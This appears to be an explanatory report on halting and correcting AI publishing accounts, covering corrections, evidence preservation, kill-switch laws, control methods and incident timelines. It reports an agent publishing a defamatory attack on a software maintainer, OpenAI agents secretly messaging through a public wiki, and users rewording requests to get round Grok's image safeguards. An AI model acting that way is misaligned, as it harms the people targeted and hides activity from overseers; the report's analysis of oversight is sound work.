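Database designers have a method for actions that they can't simply reverse. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered long jobs that would make other users wait if the database locked its records until the job finished. They proposed completing each step separately and pairing it with a compensating transaction, another step that makes up for it. If the job fails after step three, the system compensates for steps three, two and one, in that order.

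In an airline's booking system, for example, the compensating transaction for a reservation is a cancellation. It frees the seat but doesn't restore the database to its earlier state, because other customers may have made bookings in the meantime. Similarly, some readers may have cancelled their reservations at the Blue Heron before the account's owner deletes the report about it, so the owner also has to correct the claim and contact the café.

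The correction should begin by saying that the Blue Heron is open and has had no outbreak, and that yesterday's post confused it with another café. The account's owner should write and post it themselves, because the agent's posting credential is still revoked. They should separately send the café's owner a copy of the false post and explain when it appeared, how many people saw it and where copies remain, so the café can answer worried customers and ask other sites to remove their copies.

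An apology should come from the person responsible for the agent. Summer Yue's agent apologised for deleting her email, but a model can write an apology whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. The agent's owner can also offer practical help, such as paying for cancelled bookings.

The saga method also suggests planning the compensation before the action. The posting tool could save each post's address and the names of any people or businesses it mentions, so that the owner knows whom to contact. Some actions, such as emailing an accusation to thousands of people, have no good compensation, and the tool could require a person's approval before taking them.

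Compensating steps can fail, so a program may have to repeat them. Bluesky's delete instruction is safe to repeat because it will remove a post "or ensure it doesn't exist". Repeating a step that sends an apology would send duplicates, so the program should record which messages it has sent.

A single correction may miss most of the people who need it. Suppose an account has 50,000 followers and each post reaches a random tenth of them. Only 500 of the 5,000 people who saw the false post would see the correction. Publishing the correction five times would reach about 41% of the 5,000. The real figures are probably higher, because some followers read far more posts than others. The owner can also reply directly to people who shared the claim or commented on it.

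A public correction isn't always a good idea, because many posts reach hardly anyone. If only seven people saw the false report and the correction reached 5,000, almost all of those 5,000 would be hearing the rumour for the first time. In that case, the owner should delete the post, tell the café and reply to anyone who responded.

### Whether corrections work

Experiments suggest that seeing a correction reduces people's belief in a false claim. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to see a false claim alone, a false claim with a fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The false claims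 alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

Corrections may not undo all of the damage. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with more than 6,500 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when they came after a delay or when people had seen the claim several times. This is a reason to publish the correction quickly and from the agent's own account.

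Community Notes on X also seem to reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that hadn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46%, likes by 44% and views by 13.5%. Because views fell much less than reposts, people seem to become less willing to pass on a post once it has a note.

Chuai and colleagues also compared posts with and without visible notes and found a 62% average reduction in further spread. Notes roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their own posts. Both teams found a substantial fall in sharing, but neither could assign notes at random, so unmeasured differences between the posts may account for part of these effects.

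The main weakness of notes is that they arrive late. Their median delay of 15.3 hours is more than 11 half-lives of an ordinary tweet, so they mainly help with posts that keep spreading. For most of Grok's replies, a direct reply to the person who asked would do more good than a note.

Even a fast note prevents far fewer views than deletion. If a post would get 5,000 views, deleting it after 80 minutes prevents 2,500 of them. A note with the average effect that appears at the same moment prevents about 340. The other 2,160 or so views would come with a correction, but deletion is clearly better at that stage.

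Deleting the post removes a place where returning readers could have seen the correction. On some platforms, the owner can instead replace the false text with the correction. ActivityPub has an Update message for this, and W3C says servers that receive it should replace their copies with the new version. Reposts made with the platform's button would then usually show the correction too. As with a Delete, some servers may ignore the message, and editing the post doesn't change screenshots of it.

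### Removing a post without losing the evidence

A deleted post may be the best evidence of what went wrong. The researchers could study the DseWiki messages mainly because the wiki's edit history let them rebuild pages that the volunteer had deleted. They could not recover some pages, partly because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom the MJ Rathbun agent attacked, asked for the agent's account to be preserved.

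Investigators also need records that aren't public. The DseWiki researchers could read what the agents had posted but not the reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI had. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford made a related complaint about the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. He compared its terms to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

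There are also good reasons to delete everything. A preserved post can leak, and if it contains someone's address or a sexual image of a real person, keeping it may continue the harm or break the law. A public copy can also mislead other agents, as Grok's old posts misled Grok 4.

Most harmful posts don't require a choice between these aims, because the operator can remove them from public view and keep a private copy. NodeBB, a program for running forums, already separates the two steps. *Reconciling ActivityPub Deletes with NodeBB deletion* explains that its "delete" hides a post from ordinary users, while its "purge" erases the post from the database. An operator could use the same distinction in this order:

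1. **Save the post with its context.** This includes its address, time, view count, replies and images, as well as the instructions, memory and sources that the agent used. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, can later show whether anyone has altered it.
2. **Hide the post and send deletion requests to other servers.** Saving should be automatic, so that it takes seconds. If it would take longer, the operator should hide the post first, provided the platform keeps hidden posts.
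3. **Put a notice at the old address if it would help readers.** For the Blue Heron, this would be the correction.
4. **Restrict access to the saved copy.** The agent and its search tool shouldn't be able to read it.
5. **Set a date for erasing it.** The operator can extend this if an investigation or legal claim is still open.

Hiding posts on one server is easy to reverse, but other servers may treat the change as permanent. *FEP-4f05*, a proposal for ActivityPub, would let a server signal that a deletion might be temporary. A server that receives a Delete would check the post's original address. A Tombstone there would mean that the post might return. If the post itself were still there, the receiving server could keep its copy. This would help an operator who hides 80 posts and later restores 76, but only on servers that adopt the proposal.

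The notice in step three isn't suitable for every post. *The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions* advises against showing Tombstones to the public, because they confirm that a post existed. The AT Protocol allows a server to answer that a post is "gone" or "not found", and the second answer doesn't reveal whether the post ever existed. The café benefits from a visible correction, but if the agent had published someone's home address, "not found" would be the better answer.

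If material is dangerous or illegal to keep, the operator may have to save only its fingerprint and the log of how the agent produced it, without keeping a copy. The operator can still use the fingerprint to identify exact copies elsewhere.

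## Who may stop an account, and who must

The person who knows that an account should stop often cannot stop it. The owner of the Blue Heron could tell at once that the restaurant agent's report was false, but only the agent's owner and the platform could act on it. The law does little to help, because it gives few people the right to stop an account and requires even fewer to do so.

### The MJ Rathbun case

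In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented details.

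Shambaugh later charted the agent's activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted its account and blog, and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours in and posted an apology before the 59 hours were over, but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

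The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. They called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people it wrote about. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

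The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication. They had told the agent to blog often, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh, but the operator never explained why they had left the agent running for six days.

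The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when the line about standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The speed of the research and writing suggests that an agent did the work, and the operator's own prose looks quite different from the blog's. But the operator could have made up their version of events, and no outsider has seen the agent's private logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded from the information then available that there was no way to know whether the agent had acted alone.

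By Shambaugh's estimate, there is a one-in-four chance that the person with the most control over the account was behind the attack. If so, asking that person to stop it would have been useless, so somebody else needed to be able to stop it.

| Point in the case | Who could have stopped the agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The operator, by requiring approval for each post | The operator told it to publish and reply by itself |
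| Writing the attack | The provider of the model in use, if its safeguards had caught the text | The model wrote the post |
| Publication | GitHub, by blocking the account or removing the page | The post appeared on the agent's blog |
| First complaints | The operator, GitHub | The operator advised it to be more professional |
| The next six days | The operator, GitHub, any company renting out the machine | The agent kept blogging and submitting code |

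Shambaugh could close the code request, but he had no control over the blog. He argues that no central actor can shut down agents like this one, because they run on free software on people's own computers. That is true of the program, but this agent published through one GitHub account, and suspending that account would have stopped its posts there, whatever model it was using.

GitHub's terms require a person to create each account and make that person responsible for everything that happens under it. Its corporate terms apply the same rule to a "machine account", defined as one used only for automated tasks. The person registering it must give a valid email address. Someone was therefore responsible for MJ Rathbun from the start, but Shambaugh had no way to find out who.

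He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. A platform can do both by freezing an account, which blocks new posts and leaves the old ones in place. After these requests, the agent's GitHub account stopped posting.

### What each party can see and stop

The same division of knowledge and control applies to most publishing accounts.

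| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Risk of stopping wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, memory and logs | The whole system | Loses harmless posts |
| Model provider | Text sent to and from its own model | That customer's use of the model | Cuts off unrelated work |
| Platform | Posts, account activity, complaints | Posts and the account | Silences lawful speech |
| Host, if the machine is rented | Running programs and network traffic | The machine | Takes down other services, damages records |
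| Target of a post | The post and often the true facts | Contact with the account on pages the target controls | Suppresses fair criticism by complaining |
| State | What others report or the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it order | Censors, or cuts off every user of a service |

The platform is usually the best outside party to halt posting. It can act without finding the machine or identifying the model, and its action affects only one account. But it often can't judge whether a post is true. GitHub also couldn't tell whether the operator had approved the agent's insult to Shambaugh, though the insult itself was visible.

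Stopping an agent everywhere may require several companies to act together. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, compares this to the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily, and one participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez found no law or standard that requires the companies behind a shared AI system to help one another stop it.

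### Laws that require a stop

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two South Korean framework acts and two sets of Chinese rules.

Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running: one of the Korean acts, Vietnam's law and the EU's AI Act. The Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order a suspension.

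China's 2023 rules address bad posts more directly. A company offering a generative AI service must promptly stop generating and transmitting any illegal content it discovers, and remove it. Perez observes that China built these rules to control information, which is the main reason to worry about copying them.

The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. The survey also leaves out measures against a single user and laws that ban particular kinds of content, and these may matter most for a publishing account. The survey is therefore better evidence of a gap in AI law than of a lack of any legal power over posts.

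Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a "high-risk" system to let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so most publishing accounts fall outside it. An account built to sway an election would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote.

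Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system, meaning whoever uses it, to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. People who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity don't count as deployers. MJ Rathbun's operator might have qualified for that exemption, and a coding agent with a blog probably wasn't a high-risk system in any case.

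Perez identifies further weaknesses where the Act does apply. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can order anyone to press the stop button. The authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, but the deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system can also take over the original supplier's legal duties, even though the supplier still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

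Under Article 93, the European Commission has a separate power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which is one that can perform many kinds of task. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling a model would affect every account that uses it, so this is a poor remedy for one bad account.

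### Deadlines for removing posts

For most publishing accounts in Europe, the more useful law is the Digital Services Act, which applies to the sites that carry the posts. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The notice should give the exact address of the post, an explanation of why it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender is acting in good faith. The service must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the Act sets no fixed deadline.

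If the service removes the post, it must normally give the account's owner its reasons. Larger platforms must also let people appeal and, after a warning, must suspend accounts that frequently publish manifestly illegal content. The same Act requires them to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

The owner of the Blue Heron could use this procedure if the false report broke national law, for example on defamation. If a post is false and harmful but not illegal, the platform has to rely on its own rules.

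Some laws set deadlines. The table shows how many of an ordinary tweet's views each deadline would prevent if the order or request arrived as soon as the post appeared and the platform took all the time allowed. The calculation uses the 80-minute half-life from earlier.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | 59% |
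| India's 2026 rules for online platforms | Court or government order | 3 hours | 21% |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Notice from the eSafety Commissioner | Usually 24 hours | Almost none |
| US Take It Down Act | Request from the person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours | Almost none |

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from legal claims even if the image turns out to be lawful.

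These deadlines cover only the removal of particular content, so a platform could meet every one while the account kept posting. At the rate Grok reached in early January 2026, its account would have published almost a million more images of all kinds in 48 hours. A removal deadline therefore needs a second rule that stops the account from posting, or at least from posting images, after several valid complaints.

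American law gives people in Shambaugh's position less help. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a platform from defamation claims over what its users post, so a complaint about the attack would not have put GitHub under any legal deadline. Shambaugh could have sued the operator, but would first have had to identify them.

### The AI Kill Switch bill

No US law designed for AI lets the government halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but Perez notes that neither law gives the official who receives a report the power to stop the system.

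The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would exempt anyone who uses or shares such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

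The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". In one kind, a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Read literally, that definition might include MJ Rathbun's attack if the agent was using a covered model and acted on its own. It probably wouldn't if the operator had told the agent to attack. The government's power would then depend on whether the operator did so, which neither Shambaugh nor 404 Media could establish. Even if the government could issue an order, it would go to the model's provider, and the agent could switch to another provider or to a model running on the operator's own computer.

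Under the bill, a company that receives an order would have to preserve the model and its usage records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Perez points out that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

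Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

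The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside testing.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government used a law meant for exports to get two AI models withdrawn. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of security organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

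On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans.

The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

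Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In Perez's view, current laws on stopping AI have almost no provisions for this kind of gradual return tied to evidence of a repair.

A publishing account that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its model on 12 June even if nothing was wrong with the account. If its software could switch to another model, the account might have kept posting with one its operator had never tested. So an order to stop a model can cause the kind of sudden change that a staged rollout is meant to prevent.

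The order had such a wide effect because Anthropic lacked a narrower control. A law that requires companies to be able to suspend one account or one use could help, as long as they build and test those controls before an emergency. Lieu cites the episode as a reason to pass the Kill Switch bill, arguing that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds or graduated options. The bill would provide narrower options, though its definition of loss of control is very broad.

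### How widely to share the power

The best argument for letting more people stop an account is that the operator may be asleep, anonymous or responsible for the harm. The people the account writes about also never agreed to the experiment, and stopping an account by mistake usually does less harm than failing to stop one that should be stopped.

The same power can be used to suppress true reports. If the outbreak at the Blue Heron had been real, the café's owner would have had an even stronger motive to complain, and a platform that paused the account automatically would have hidden a health warning. A government could also call a report of its own misconduct a dangerous AI error. The secrecy around the Fable 5 order makes this risk harder to dismiss, because outsiders couldn't check the government's reasons.

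Short deadlines can make mistakes more likely. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down rules that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal hate speech, and one hour after an official request to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. It found that the rules restricted free expression too much. It objected to the 24-hour rule partly because heavy penalties and little time to judge would push platforms to remove lawful posts.

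Attackers can also pose as someone with authority. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible order to stop is as easy to hijack as it is to stop. It should therefore verify who sent an order and whether that person has the right to give it. The agent itself shouldn't make that judgment.

Supporters of wide powers can answer much of this by separating a brief pause from a lasting removal, and by arguing that the more people can use a power, the less lasting its effect should be. A person whom an account names could be allowed to pause further posts about them for one day, once per subject, while a reviewer checks the claim. A platform could freeze the whole account after several valid complaints, subject to an appeal. For state orders, Perez proposes requiring serious and imminent harm, written reasons, a short expiry date, conditions for resuming and prompt review.

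This answer is weaker for news and politics, where a one-day pause on the eve of an election can do as much damage as a permanent ban. For accounts that cover public affairs, a pause at the target's request should probably wait for a reviewer, even though some false posts will then spread for longer.

Shambaugh wants AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, owners to be liable for them, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. Such rules would make it easier to find someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, but they could also expose dissidents and whistleblowers who use an agent to publish anonymously. A platform could instead keep a private emergency contact for each automated account and reveal the person's name only under a court order. If the contact didn't answer an urgent complaint within an hour, the platform would freeze the account. GitHub could have applied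 that rule to MJ Rathbun without deciding whether the post was defamatory.

### Who is on call

Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell and became caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

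An operator with several staff should name one person for each shift who can halt the account without asking anybody, so that staff don't have to discuss who should decide. The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The person also needs a backup. If the first person has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, one alarm in five goes unanswered in that time. If the system pages three such people in turn, ten minutes apart, and their chances of answering are independent, at least one answers within 30 minutes in 99.2% of cases. That leaves at least 25 of the example account's 55 minutes. A phone outage could affect all three people, so the automatic halt should stay in place as a fallback.

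Staff will hesitate to stop an account if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm but not for waiting. An operator who wants the account stopped in time has to make stopping it by mistake safer for the employee than waiting.

Existing law offers little protection to employees who stop an account. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The EU extends its general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. These laws protect people who report a problem, so they would probably not protect an employee who takes a popular account offline because of a possible libel.

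The operator can promise in writing not to punish anyone for a halt made in good faith, even if the alarm was false. To qualify, the person should have been on call or had another reason to think they were authorised. They should also have recorded what they saw and promptly told a colleague. The promise shouldn't cover someone who halts an account to settle a grudge or hide a mistake. A different person should review the halt and decide on the restart, so that whoever stopped the account doesn't have to defend the halt while trying to fix the fault.

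A private owner has no staff to put on call, but can give a trusted friend a control that only halts the account. The friend doesn't need the posting credential or access to the agent's memory. The owner should agree in advance that the friend may use the control without contacting the owner first, since the friend is most likely to need it when the owner is asleep or on a plane.

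## How the methods compare, and how long real stops have taken

To compare staged rollouts, circuit breakers and manual flags, suppose the operator of the example account edits its instructions, and the edit makes one post in twenty harmful. The account still publishes 60 posts an hour with 5,000 views each, so the fault produces three harmful posts an hour, which together get 15,000 views. The operator's budget is still 20,000 views.

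### One fault, with and without controls

**No control.** Nobody checks the posts, and the operator learns of the problem from readers after a day.

24 × 15,000 = 360,000 views

**Staged rollout.** For 12 hours, the account uses the new instructions for one post in ten, which makes 72 posts. On average, 3.6 of these are harmful and together get 18,000 views. The account then returns to the old instructions while the operator reads the 72 posts. If the operator recognises four harmful posts in five, each post has a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance that none does is 0.96^72, or 5.3%. In that case, the operator applies the new instructions to the whole account, and they run for a day.

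18,000 + 0.053 × 360,000 ≈ 37,000 views

About half of that average comes from the one release in 19 that slips through.

**Circuit breaker.** With the running sum's threshold at 85, the breaker halts the account after an average of 78 minutes.

1.3 × 15,000 = 19,500 views

**Manual flag.** The same classifier sends every flagged post to the operator's phone. One flag is enough because the operator can judge the post, whereas the breaker has to wait for several. An average of 1.25 harmful posts go out by the time the classifier first flags one. The operator then needs 20 minutes to see the alert, judge the post and turn off posting, during which one more harmful post goes out. A third of alerts arrive during the operator's eight hours of sleep and wait four hours on average, which adds four harmful posts to the overall average.

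(1.25 + 1 + 4) × 5,000 = 31,250 views

The figure is only 11,250 while the operator is awake, so the flag works better than the breaker during the day but worse at night. The operator also gets about 14 false alerts a day.

**With all three methods**, if the edit still affects just one post in ten until somebody finds the fault, 0.3 harmful posts go out an hour. The first catch still takes 1.25 harmful posts, but the operator's average delay of 100 minutes adds only half a post.

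(1.25 + 0.5) × 5,000 = 8,750 views

Even if the alert comes just after the operator has fallen asleep, exposure is 18,750 views, which is within the budget. The breaker hardly matters here, because at six posts an hour it takes about 13 hours to trip. It does matter if the edit makes every post harmful. About 50 harmful posts could then go out while the operator sleeps, whereas the breaker would halt the new version after an average of 3.75 posts.

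The ranking changes when the account posts faster. The table assumes that the faster account's operator shortens the trial stage to 72 minutes, which still gives 72 posts to read.

| Control | Views at 60 posts an hour | Views at 600 posts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 3.6 million |
| Staged rollout | 37,000 | 208,000 |
| Circuit breaker | 19,500 | 19,500 |
| Manual flag | 31,250 | 256,000 |
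| All three | 8,750 | Under 19,500 |

The breaker counts posts, so its figure doesn't change. With the flag, the account keeps posting until the operator acts, so exposure grows almost in proportion to the account's speed.

| Method | What it limits | How fast it acts | What must be ready | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Harmful posts caused by a change | At the end of each stage | The old version, a way to split posts, a reader | Faults that no release caused, rare triggers |
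| Circuit breaker | How long a detectable fault lasts | Minutes, or less on a fast account | A classifier, a tested threshold, a separate program that holds the credential | Polite errors |
| Manual flag | Time from a decision to the last post | Seconds, once somebody decides | A tested switch, somebody on call | Anything nobody notices |

All these calculations depend on the classifier. None of the three controls would catch a false memory like the Blue Heron claim, so the operator would still wait a day to hear from readers, and exposure would again be 360,000 views. A report button that reached an awake operator within two hours would cut that to about 35,000.

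### Grok's altered photos

In the Grok image episode of December 2025 and January 2026, volume jumped and the response took days. Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter somebody's photo, and it would post the result publicly. From late December, many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting on 31 December, the account posted more than 4.4 million images.

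Estimates of how many were sexualised differ widely. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. They also checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, which gives at least 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and from this estimated a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute.

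Most of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from what each group counted. Conger and colleagues counted only women and called their estimate conservative. The Center also counted men and children, and its definition covered anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. That would include Musk's bikini picture, so the three million images probably include many that nobody objected to. Both samples are far too large for chance to explain the gap, and the Center's two extra days don't explain it either, since they added only about 200,000 images.

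The Center's estimate of sexualised images of children is less precise. Its sample contained 101, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

A third count was lower. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours early in the week of 5 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Even at that rate, each day of delay meant about 161,000 more images. The daily average was 200,000 in the count by Conger and colleagues and 273,000 in the Center's.

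X restricted the feature in steps. On 8 January it limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features, which sharply cut the number of images, but paying users could continue. On 14 January X announced a block on editing images of real people in revealing clothing through the Grok account. The block covered all users, including paying ones, according to the German broadcaster DW. X also promised to block such content in places where it was illegal (Associated Press, *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*, 2026). The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't working yet.

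A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. X had blocked certain requests, but users could get around that by rewording them or using Grok's app or website. Turning off all image replies would have been cruder, but it would have blocked every version of the request on the public account.

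### Volume multiplied by delay

Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. If 41% of them were sexualised, which is probably too high, that was about 128,000 sexualised images. In the next nine days it posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images, a 14-fold increase. At that rate, X would have had to act within about 15 hours to keep the second period's total to 128,000.

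X knew of the problem by 5 January, when Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted it and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the news agency RTTNews. The first restriction came three days after Ofcom's message. At the average rate that Conger and colleagues found, Grok posted about 600,000 more sexualised images of women in those three days.

X hasn't explained the delay. On 6 January its head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A company has less reason to hurry when the fault is also bringing in users, though this doesn't show that X waited on purpose. Staffing may also have contributed to the delay. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three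 people for most of 2025. X had also left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports under the Act.

Regulators put pressure on X, but they opened their formal cases only after the first restriction. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful material. Ofcom had found that accounts with no age check could still see some pornography. X had fixed this flaw, which Ofcom said wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

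The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission didn't think immediate measures were necessary, apparently because X kept adjusting its filters. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. An investigation that lasts most of a year can't stop the fault that prompted it, though it can change how a company prepares for the next one.

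### How long other stops took

The table shows how long it took to stop each incident described so far, with the time broken down where published records give enough detail. The time for Grok's images runs to the first restriction, and the time for GPT-4o runs to the end of the rollback.

| Incident | Until somebody noticed | From then to the stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, first run | Not published | Not published | At most 16 hours |
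| Grok, July 2025 | Up to 13 hours | At least 3 hours | 16 hours |
| Grok images | Up to 5 days | At least 3 days | 8 days |
| MJ Rathbun | Not published | Not published | At least 6 days |
| DseWiki | 9 days | 20 days | 29 days |
| GPT-4o | Not published | Not published | About 5 days |
| Knight Capital | Not published | Not published | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | Not published | Not published | 78 minutes |
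| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 minutes | 38 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | 25 minutes |

The start date of the DseWiki episode is debatable. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first test edits, made on another wiki, to 11 May. Counting from then would make the episode 42 days long.

The software failures ended within 78 minutes, while the AI accounts took hours to weeks to stop, probably in part because a harmful post is harder to detect than a crash.

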